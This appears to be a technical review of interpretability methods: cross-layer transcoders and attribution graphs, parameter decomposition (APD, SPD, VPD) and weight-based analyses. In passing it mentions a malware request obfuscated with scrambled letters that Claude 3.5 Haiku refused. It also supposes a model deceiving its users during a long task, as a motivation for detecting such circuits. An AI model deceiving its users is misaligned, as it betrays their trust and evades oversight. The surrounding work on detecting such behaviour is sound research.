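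The error terms would produce the exact agreement in the last column for any CLT, so that agreement is no evidence that the CLT is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes less accurate away from it. The approximation 9 + 6(x − 3) equals x² at x = 3, but at x = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. Similarly, the local model may respond differently from the original when someone changes a feature, so researchers also test it by intervention.

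The local model's advantage is its simplicity. With attention and normalisation frozen, the only non-linear steps are the features' thresholds. Everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model for one prompt. It has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

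A(s→t) = z_s · Σ_ℓ (d_{s,ℓ} · J_ℓ e_t)

Here z_s is the strength of the source, d_{s,ℓ} is what it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder direction. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target. The Jacobian J_ℓ carries what the source writes at layer ℓ to the target's position and layer. It adds up all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but excludes routes through other features, which have their own edges. If no attention head is involved, J_ℓ is the identity and the formula reduces to the transcoder's dot product, summed over the layers the source writes to.

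The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. If they are 5, 2 and −1, the input is 6, and the first source accounts for most of it. Edges between SAE features don't add up exactly, because they have to pass through a real MLP. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that a single backward pass computes all the edges into one node. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), computing a whole graph limited to the 7,500 most influential features took seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

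Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. Each edge is then a share of the target's input. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other node, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose feature Q supplies 60% of an output's input, and feature P supplies 50% of Q's input and 10% of the output's input directly. P's influence on the output is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output. Among what remains, it then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

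Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with an invented name. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" for "Digital". These first-letter features feed into features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", and then into the output. Other features respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for one word, the features for its letter weakened as expected.

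Ameisen and colleagues had to simplify the graph by hand to produce this account. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All three fed into the same later features, so the researchers merged them into one "supernode". They tried to automate such grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show because attention is frozen.

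Error terms create a different gap. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request whose words had scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because unusual inputs are often the ones that most need an explanation.

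### Are the extra connections worth their cost?

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and with the model's own neurons. For the neurons, they set all activations below a threshold to zero. CLTs did better than PLTs on reconstruction, sparsity and automated ratings of interpretability, and both did much better than the neurons. Replacement models built from CLTs also matched the original model's top token more often than those built from PLTs.

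The clearest difference was in the graphs. For one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT of 10 million features and 3.7 with PLTs of the same total size. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT graph reduced to features in layer 1. Shorter paths make the graph easier to read and are less likely to be broken by a single missing feature. But if the original model passes the information along in seven steps, the CLT graph hides them.

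Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much of error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than ending at an error term. The completeness score is more lenient and gives credit for each node whose inputs are mostly features. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the PLT graph 0.37. Their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. An error at any step of a path lowers the replacement score, so the CLT's shorter paths may explain part of its lead.

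A CLT takes more compute to train than PLTs with the same number of features, because each CLT feature needs a decoder for every layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, the CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder weights. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, CLTs still do better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others, because they need far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. They add that PLTs, or even raw neurons, would still produce useful graphs.

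A study by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind largely confirmed this in August 2025. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2, giving the PLTs four times as many features so that both had roughly the same number of weights. CLTs had higher replacement scores at the levels of sparsity that matter for reading graphs, but the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

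The study also tried to get the benefits with fewer resources. A skip transcoder adds a linear map from the MLP's input to its output, alongside the sparse features. On GPT-2 this reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score. In another experiment, further training on the original model's output reduced the KL divergence of a skip transcoder's replacement model from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A substitute can therefore imitate the model's behaviour better without giving a more complete graph.

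The advantage of CLTs may also depend on the kind of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares the two designs in an image classifier and finds very similar accuracy after replacement. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced only late layers and got worse when they replaced the MLPs in all layers for all parts of the image. The reason to use CLTs in that setting is their explicit links between layers rather than better imitation.

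### Open tools

Anthropic's original CLTs are not public, but other researchers can now build attribution graphs for open models. Hanna and colleagues built the circuit-tracer library, which works with both PLTs and CLTs. They used it with a CLT of 2.5 million features to reproduce in Gemma 2 2B a result from Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". Suppressing these features and boosting those for California changed the top answer to "Sacramento".

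In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a larger collection of transcoders, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025; McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). It includes PLTs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The number of weights in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation unless the software skips inactive features.

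*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software for training CLTs on open models. Its main example is a CLT with 65,536 features for each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. This CLT needs 136 decoder matrices, whereas PLTs would need 16. Since the residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, the 136 matrices contain about 18 billion weights, while the model itself has little more than 1 billion parameters. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. The stored activations would have filled about 20 terabytes, but Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 terabytes by rounding and compressing them.

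On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95, with 70–80% of the variance explained. The replacement score describes a graph in which error terms have already corrected the output, while the 50% agreement from the 18-layer model was measured without error terms, so the two figures don't show that the open CLTs are better. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes the same distinction. It classes the replacement score with measures of reconstruction, and judges replacement by the KL divergence and top-token agreement of the whole swapped model. It argues that a replacement model should be able to explain the behaviour on its own and react to changes as the original does.

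Other extensions address the frozen attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, now supports graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include both sparse attention units and transcoder features.

With several open CLTs available, researchers can also check how far a finding depends on the particular CLT. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) uses the same procedure with different CLTs to study how models plan rhymes. It reports how many times more likely the intended new word became after an intervention on the features. The largest increase ranged from about fourfold to more than a millionfold, depending on the CLT rather than the underlying model. Part of this range comes from dividing by tiny starting probabilities. In one case, a 157-fold increase still left the word with a probability below one in 100,000. But the final probabilities also differed greatly, from at most five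 in a million with one family of CLTs to between 0.48 and 0.85 with another.

Goodfire used its own CLT to revisit the greater-than task in GPT-2. Its *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that the CLT found interesting structure with little guidance, but may break a mechanism up differently from other methods. For a war that began in 1711, the joint study describes a feature that is active only for years ending close to 11, and that promotes larger numbers and suppresses smaller ones. Other features promote large numbers whatever the starting year, and one promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help to find a later year. Earlier work on neurons described the same behaviour more generally. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from the pressure towards sparsity, and suggest comparing graphs for many years to recover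 the general rule.

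## The case for splitting up the parameters

A transcoder's training doesn't tie its features to the network's weights, so the features can reflect the sparsity penalty as much as the network. Parameter decomposition provides that tie by splitting the weights into simple pieces that must add up to the originals. It also looks for the few pieces the network needs on each input. Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and their collaborators developed the approach at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and later at Goodfire.

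### Why start from the weights

A network's parameters store everything it learns in training, so Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues look for its mechanisms there in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). All N parameters written in a row form a vector with N entries, and a mechanism can be a vector of the same length. The full vector produces all of the network's behavior, a vector of zeros produces none, and each mechanism produces part of it. In their example, a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector in parameter space holds it. Removing that vector should change the network's output only on texts where it uses the fact.

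Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder can compute things the original MLP layer cannot, because it has a different functional form: it is much wider and often uses a different non-linearity. Its trainer must guess in advance what form the network's computation takes, and a wrong guess may produce an internal structure different from the network's. Parameter components avoid this guess, because any combination of them is a valid setting of the original network's weights.

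A network can compute min(a, b) with two neurons. When a and b are each 0 or 1, a transcoder can match that network exactly with the single unit ReLU(a + b − 1). Parameter components must add up to the weights of the original two neurons, so together they compute min(a, b) on every input. But this does not guarantee that the individual components correspond to steps the network takes.

Splitting up the parameters works as easily on attention matrices as on MLPs. It also lets people edit a piece directly, because each piece is part of the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues did this to change which emoticons a model writes.

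Braun and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to avoid feature splitting as well. Suppose a layer doubles a two-dimensional vector. A transcoder can have one feature for each of eight directions, or sixteen, or more, and a finer set needs fewer active features per input for the same accuracy. The layer's matrix is twice the identity, which can be built from two simple pieces. Braun and colleagues argue that further pieces would stop the total from matching the weights. This argument is incomplete, because one unused filler piece can make any set of pieces add up to the weights. Preventing feature splitting therefore requires a stricter rule about which pieces one can remove.

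### Removing pieces in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues state four requirements for a good decomposition:

1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. Each input needs as few components as possible.
3. On each input, one can remove any subset of the components it does not need, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

They use removal in any combination as their working definition of mechanistic faithfulness. The test is indirect because it compares the network's final outputs, not its intermediate steps, but it is much harder to pass than it looks.

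A small example shows why the combinations matter. The matrix

W = [2 0; 0 3]

doubles the first coordinate of its input and triples the second. The natural decomposition has one piece for each coordinate. Now add two more pieces, one that multiplies the first coordinate by 5 and one that multiplies it by −5. All four still add up to W. For the input (1, 0), the first coordinate of the output depends on which of the added pieces remain.

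| Added pieces that remain | First coordinate of the output |
|---|---|
| Both | 2 + 5 − 5 = 2 |
| Neither | 2 |
| Only the +5 piece | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Only the −5 piece | 2 − 5 = −3 |

If a researcher only tries removing both pieces at once, the output stays at 2 and the pieces look unnecessary. The decomposition could then contain two large pieces that correspond to nothing in the network. Removing just one of them changes the output to −3 or 7, so under the stricter rule both count as needed on this input. This makes the description longer, and a training procedure that penalises length can reduce the penalty by shrinking them to zero.

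Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, in which one invents a separate component for each text in the training data. Its weights reproduce the network's output on that text, and it is labeled as needed only for that text. A filler component, equal to the network's weights minus the sum of all the other components, is labeled as needed for no text. The components add up to the network's weights, and for each text, removing all the components except its own at once leaves the output correct. But the result is a lookup table of the training data, which one could build without looking inside the network and which would be useless on a new text. The table fails the stricter rule because keeping a second text's component alongside the first disturbs the output.

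The same rule should allow researchers to combine explanations of single texts. Let S₁ be the set of components that the network needs on text x₁, and S₂ the set it needs on x₂. If unneeded components never interfere, then

output on x₁ with S₁ ≈ output on x₁ with S₁ and S₂ together

output on x₂ with S₂ ≈ output on x₂ with S₁ and S₂ together

One set of weights then accounts for both texts. A researcher could add more texts to eventually explain a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and in principle the entire network. This approach would fail for the lookup table as soon as the researcher added a second text.

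### Attribution-based decomposition

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It aimed to find simple components that add up to the network's weights, with only a few needed for each input. It did not test whether the rest could be removed in any combination.

APD starts with a set of candidate components, each as large as the network. For a batch of inputs, it uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights, to estimate how much each component matters. It keeps the components with the highest estimates and trains their sum to produce the same output as the full network. The researcher has to choose in advance how many components to keep.

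Another loss term pushes the combined components to match the original weights, and a third penalises the rank of each active component to keep it simple. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the toy model of superposition, with five features in two dimensions, which computes

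x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. If only one feature is present, the network uses only that feature's column, so the expected mechanisms are the five columns. Standard ways of factoring a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, cannot find these five columns because they produce at most as many pieces as the rank of W, which is two.

Another network had only 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, so it had to spread each function over several neurons that also served other functions. A variant with the 50 neurons divided between two layers tested whether a component could span both.

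APD largely succeeded on all three. In the 50-neuron network, Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at random on each run. The output hardly changed if they kept the components for the inputs that were present, but changed a lot otherwise. However, some components also contained part of a second function, and this mixing was worse in the two-layer network.

The method required too much computation for anything larger. Because each component is as big as the network, the computation could in the worst case grow with the square of the number of parameters. The method was also very sensitive to its settings, especially the number of components to keep, which nobody would know in advance for a real language model.

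### Learned importances and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper and more stable method, SPD, in June 2025. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Subcomponent c contributes u_c(v_c · x), which is the vector u_c scaled by how far the input x points along v_c. The number of subcomponents C can exceed the rank of the matrix, which allows the method to separate mechanisms in superposition. Subcomponents also take much less storage than full-size pieces. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a full-size piece has about 2.4 million entries, while the two vectors of a subcomponent have 3,840 in total.

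SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, instead of estimating importance from gradients as the earlier method did. A g of 0 means the subcomponent can be wholly or partly removed on this input, and a g of 1 means it has to stay. A penalty on the sum of gᵖ, for some power p, pushes the predictions down, so a subcomponent gets a high importance only if removing it would make the output worse.

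The predictions set limits on how strongly SPD weakens each subcomponent. It multiplies subcomponent c by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. At g = 1 the mask is always 1. At g = 0 it can be anything from 0 to 1, and at g = 0.6 anything from 0.6 to 1. SPD then runs the network with the weights

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ

and trains its output to match the original. With new random numbers at every step, training tries out many combinations of removals. In the example with diag(2, 3), the first coordinate would become 2 + 5(r₁ − r₂), which is right on average but has a mean squared error of about 4.2. The only ways to get rid of this error are to declare both pieces important or to shrink them.

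The random numbers also keep the importance predictor from working out the network's answers itself. If the masks were equal to g, the predictor could learn to switch on whichever piece gives the right answer for each input, much as in the lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a decomposition trained this way would match the original almost perfectly without capturing any more of its computation.

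Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey repeated the earlier tests and added harder ones. One new test used the superposition model with an identity matrix inserted in the middle, which leaves its input unchanged. The matrix has a rank of only two, but it passes along all five features, so a method prone to feature splitting might divide it into five pieces.

| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Finds the 5 columns, about 11% too short | Finds the 5 columns, with lengths within 1% |
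| The same with an identity matrix in the middle | Fails | Finds the 5 columns, plus 2 pieces that add up to the identity |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons in one layer | One component per function, some with part of a second | One input piece per function; the output matrix acts as one block |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons across two layers | As in one layer, with more mixing | As in one layer, with slightly oversized contributions from some neurons |
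| 102 functions on 51 neurons across three layers | Struggles | As in one layer |

The identity result is good evidence against feature splitting in a case where the right answer is clear. The result for the 50-neuron network is harder to judge. APD had divided the network's output matrix into 100 pieces, one per function, while SPD found 50 pieces that nearly every input needs, so together they form a single block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD is right and APD went wrong because the number of active components was badly chosen. But they had been unsure which answer to expect, so this part of the test does not show that SPD recovers a known mechanism. The results for two and three layers also varied with the random seed.

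*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers and applied it to a toy model and a single layer of GPT-2 small. The paper also describes a related method, local loss landscape decomposition, which finds sparsely active directions in parameter space by reconstructing gradients rather than weights. Nobody had yet decomposed a whole language model, and when the Goodfire team tried, they found that random masks were too weak a test.

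### Worst-case masks

Random masks can miss serious faults because many small errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 pieces of a matrix are judged unnecessary for an input, but 50 of them add 0.1 to some output and the other 50 subtract 0.1. The typical error with random masks is only about 0.3, but keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones gives an error of 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary in their next method, adversarial parameter decomposition, released in spring 2026. They abbreviate it to VPD because APD was already in use. The masking rule is the same as in SPD, but an optimiser now searches for the values of r that make the output as wrong as possible. It cannot affect a subcomponent with an importance of 1, because that subcomponent's mask is always 1. To save time, the optimiser starts each training step from its previous values of r and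 improves them in three small steps.

VPD minimises the sum of five terms:

loss = β₁·L_adversarial + β₂·L_random + β₃·L_importance + β₄·L_frequency + β₅·L_remainder

| Term | What it measures | Weight β |
|---|---|---|
| L_adversarial | KL divergence between the original output and the output under worst-case masks | 0.5 |
| L_random | The same divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| L_importance | Sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
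| L_frequency | Sum of s·log₂(1 + s) over all subcomponents, divided by the number of tokens, where s is a subcomponent's total of gᵖ over the batch | 0.0001 |
| L_remainder | Mean squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

The weights β don't rank the terms by importance, because the terms have very different sizes. The remainder is whatever the subcomponents don't cover. VPD treats it as an extra component, so the pieces add up exactly, and fixes its importance at 0, so the masks can remove any amount of it. A filler like the one in the lookup table would therefore damage the output whenever the masks left part of it in.

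The frequency term is included because a rank-one subcomponent is not necessarily simple. If two unrelated mechanisms share a read direction or a write direction, their sum still has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Separating the two jobs does not reduce the importance term. If p is close to 0, that term is 100 for one subcomponent that matters on 100 tokens, and also 100 for two that matter on 50 tokens each. Splitting does reduce the frequency term, which before averaging is about 666 for the single subcomponent and 567 for the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error, and they are not confident it is the best choice.

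An adversary can also be too strict. When a network packs many circuits into one layer, the idle ones add a little noise, some positive and some negative. This noise normally cancels, as it does for the 100 small pieces above, so the idle circuits should count as unneeded. But an adversary that can pick a different combination for each text can keep only the positive noise and make the decomposition look broken. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that it finds systematic faults rather than quirks of a single text.

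Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people would realistically make, such as deleting everything related to biology. VPD withstands a short search by the adversary but not a long one, and they say it is unclear whether explanations from the current decomposition would combine as their argument requires. The strongest reason for preferring parameter components is therefore a property that the method aims for but has not yet been shown to have.

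### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer that they trained on part of The Pile, a large public collection of text. The model has 67 million parameters, and they decomposed the 28 million that lie outside the embeddings. These form 24 matrices, with four for attention and two for the MLP in each layer.

Training began with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. An average token position needs about 205 of these, or 2.1%. The last layer accounts for 92 of the 205 and the second layer for only 19.

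This sparsity makes the model less accurate. The original model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71. With all the subcomponents switched on and only the remainder removed, the loss is 2.72. With only the subcomponents whose importance is above zero, it is 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The 205 subcomponents therefore reproduce much of what the model does, but not the improvements it gained over the rest of its training.

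The move to rank one made the calculation possible. Full-size versions of the 38,912 components would contain about 1.1 trillion numbers, whereas the rank-one versions contain about 121 million. The importance predictor, which determines which components are in use, is now larger than the components themselves. It is a transformer with eight layers and about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. It reads activations from every layer and from the full context, including later tokens, as *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) notes in describing its own implementation of VPD. Reading later tokens makes some sense, because what a model computes at one token may matter only for a prediction several tokens later. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to need a bigger predictor for larger models.

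A case study by Bushnaq and colleagues shows the practical effect of worst-case masks. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. They searched for a small set of subcomponents that could produce this prediction. When they tested candidates by removing everything else to the extent the importances allowed, they found a graph of 14 subcomponents that predicted the bracket correctly, but the same graph failed completely under adversarial masks.

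They then used the adversary in the search itself and found a much more complex graph, in which attention in the second layer carries information about the opening bracket. To check this, they removed the relevant attention outputs from the original model at the last token, and the probability of the bracket fell to 0.015. When they removed the same outputs from the larger graph, the probability stayed close to 1 with the gentler masks, as if these outputs did not matter. With adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, much closer to the original model's result. A single example cannot show how often the gentler test misleads, but many methods for finding circuits rely on similar tests.

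### Grouping the pieces

A VPD subcomponent is a rank-one part of a single matrix, whereas a mechanism may have a higher rank or involve several matrices. The subcomponents therefore have to be grouped into full components. APD didn't need this step because its components covered the whole network. In the SPD experiments, the right groups were obvious from the design of the toy models.

For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote an explicit clustering algorithm. It looks for the grouping with the lowest cost

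cost = Σᵢ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α · rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of token positions that need at least one member of group i, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The term log₂ k is the number of bits it takes to name one group out of k. The term α·rᵢ is the cost of describing what is in it. Merging two subcomponents saves a name whenever the network needs both, but makes the description longer than necessary whenever it needs only one.

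The setting α determines how often two subcomponents must occur together for merging them to be worthwhile. In a decomposition with 10,000 groups and α set to 10, merging two equally common subcomponents is worthwhile when at least 60% of the positions that need one also need the other. If α is 60, the threshold rises to about 90%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, so the groups they report may not be the best ones.

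A more basic weakness is that the algorithm only detects that subcomponents work together if they matter at the same token position. Attention compares a query at one token with a key at another, so two subcomponents that always work together may never be important at the same position. Training may also be stricter than necessary, because VPD requires that two unneeded subcomponents can be removed independently, even if clustering later places them in a single component that would only ever be removed as a whole.

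The penalties also favour mechanisms that stay within one layer. A mechanism spread over four layers needs at least four subcomponents, and each adds to the importance term. The CLT's sparsity penalty has the opposite tendency, since a feature that spans layers adds little to it.

There is some evidence that grouping by joint use works. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared ten ways of measuring whether two subcomponents belong together. Mayner tested them on 20 decompositions of toy networks and scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the known mechanisms and about 0 for a random grouping. Grouping by joint importance scored 0.99. Mayner had predicted that grouping subcomponents by the similarity of their effects on the output would do better, but it scored −0.01.

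These toy networks suit joint importance especially well because each mechanism handles one input feature, so its parts in different layers are used on exactly the same inputs. Mayner also told the algorithm how many groups to find. On 27 artificial decompositions with a different design, joint importance did no better than chance, while similarity of effects scored 0.36.

The 67-million-parameter model has no known mechanisms to compare with, so Mayner checked whether the groups preserved its behaviour. Grouping by joint importance again did better than the alternatives. For the text "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the expected next word was "her". Removing the groups that this method picked out for the prediction cut the probability of "her" by a factor of about 1.5 million, and keeping only those groups restored almost all of it. Keeping only groups based on two kinds of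 gradient information restored hardly any of it.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used clustering in their analysis because they found that most subcomponents made sense individually. That is convenient for studying one prompt at a time. But the original aim was to find whole mechanisms, such as everything involved in storing and using the fact that the sky is blue, and doing this for a language model still depends on clustering, the least developed part of the method.

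### Circuits that are always in use

One objection to parameter decomposition is that it relies on circuits being used rarely, because it separates pieces by finding inputs on which each one is unnecessary. But some of the circuits that matter most for safety may almost always be active. If a model were deceiving its users throughout a long task, for instance, the circuits behind the deception might be active on a large share of its tokens.

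The developers reply that VPD can find subcomponents that matter on nearly every token. For example, it captures attention to the previous token, a very general behaviour, with one subcomponent in a query matrix and one in a key matrix. They concede that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were needed on every token. If each circuit is idle some of the time, VPD should in theory be able to separate them, because doing so lowers the loss. But the developers do not know whether training would achieve this when the circuits are very common.

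The identity matrix from the toy model shows why constant use is a problem. One can write it as a sum of two rank-one pieces in many ways, including these two:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

If every input needs both pieces, all five terms of the VPD loss are the same for either choice. This is harmless for an identity matrix, where only the total matters, but if the matrix contained two distinct circuits that were always active together, the loss would give VPD no basis for separating them. The method therefore requires circuits to differ in when the network uses them, which is a weaker condition than being rarely active. It is not yet known whether the important circuits of a large model meet this condition, because the largest decomposition so far is of a small model that was not trained to act as an assistant or agent.

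### Short descriptions of what?

Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that VPD optimises a stand-in for their real goal. It searches for short descriptions of the parameters the network needs on each input, but they want a short description of the computation, including what happens at the non-linear steps. They know of no general way to measure how simple a computation is.

Two neurons can use the same piece of a weight matrix and still compute different things. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and one that computes ReLU(a + b) both need a single input piece, which reads a + b. On inputs of 0 and 1, the first detects whether a and b are both present, and the second counts how many of them are. The difference comes from the bias and its interaction with the ReLU, which a list of the weight matrix's pieces does not include. In a real MLP, many pieces write to the same neurons, so the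 effect of each may depend on which others are in use.

The attribution graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues build from subcomponents have a similar gap. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. The team has begun to measure how subcomponents interact at the neurons. The first results suggest that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, which the team finds encouraging but far from conclusive.

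## The case for reading weights directly

Parameter decomposition needs text to identify which pieces of a weight matrix matter. A more direct approach is to look for structure in the matrices without running the model. The weights are the same for every input, so a mechanism read from them should also hold on inputs that nobody tested. In practice, most of the methods below still need some data.

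### Multiplying the attention matrices

An attention head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which produce its queries, keys, values and output. Each one is hard to interpret alone because the head's internal coordinates are arbitrary. Rotating the queries and keys together, for instance, changes both matrices but none of the attention scores. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply the matrices in pairs. If xᵢ is the residual stream at the current token and xⱼ the stream at an earlier one, then, apart from a constant factor,

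score = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

what the head copies from xⱼ = W_O W_V xⱼ

An attention head's QK circuit, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends, and its OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines what the head writes as a result.

In a one-layer transformer without MLPs, each attention head takes token embeddings as its direct input. Multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding matrix on one side and the output matrix on the other gives a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another. The QK circuit gives a similar table of which tokens attend to which. Together, the two tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns such as "keep … in mind", where an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely.

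These tables come from the weights alone, but they do not give the model's predictions. A head's attention is divided among positions, so a high score for "keep" has little effect if another token in the text scores higher. In deeper models, the stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers, so a table of tokens no longer covers everything a head reads.

Another early approach was the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

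W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term in a weight matrix's singular value decomposition reads one direction v and writes one direction u, with a strength σ. The v's are at right angles to one another, as are the u's. Beren Millidge and Sid Black found in 2022 that these directions are often interpretable in transformers, according to *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024). But features in superposition are not at right angles, so singular vectors cannot match them all. A large σ also doesn't mean that the model relies on a direction, because a term's contribution depends on the size of the inputs along v as well. If inputs typically measure 0.01 along v, a term with σ = 10 contributes only 0.1, whereas a term with σ = 1 contributes 5 if inputs measure 5 along its v.

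### Sorting directions by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sort directions in the weights by curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss bends as the weights move away from their trained values. Earlier research had linked high curvature to memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues point out that the high-curvature direction differs from one memorised example to the next, so the loss averaged over many examples is nearly flat along each of these directions.

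Suppose 100 memorised texts each produce a curvature of 10 along their own private direction, and all of them produce a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. Averaged over the 100 texts, the curvature is 1 for the shared direction and 0.1 for each private one. Directions used for general skills should therefore rank near the top, and those used for memorised text near the bottom.

The full table of curvatures for a weight matrix would be far too large, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it. They run the model on about 20 million tokens and record the inputs x to the matrix and the gradients g of the loss at its outputs. They then average xxᵀ to get a matrix A, with eigenvectors vⱼ and eigenvalues μⱼ, and ggᵀ to get a matrix G, with eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. This gives

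W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

curvature of term (i, j) ≈ λᵢμⱼ

A term ranks high if inputs are often large along vⱼ and the loss is sensitive to outputs along uᵢ. The edit keeps the terms with the highest curvature and sets the rest to zero.

The test used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens of it, reproduced the next 48 exactly. In layer 22, activations along the bottom half of the directions were 23.1% stronger on memorised text than on other text, while activations along the top 10% were 26% stronger on the other text. Singular vectors were less consistently ordered.

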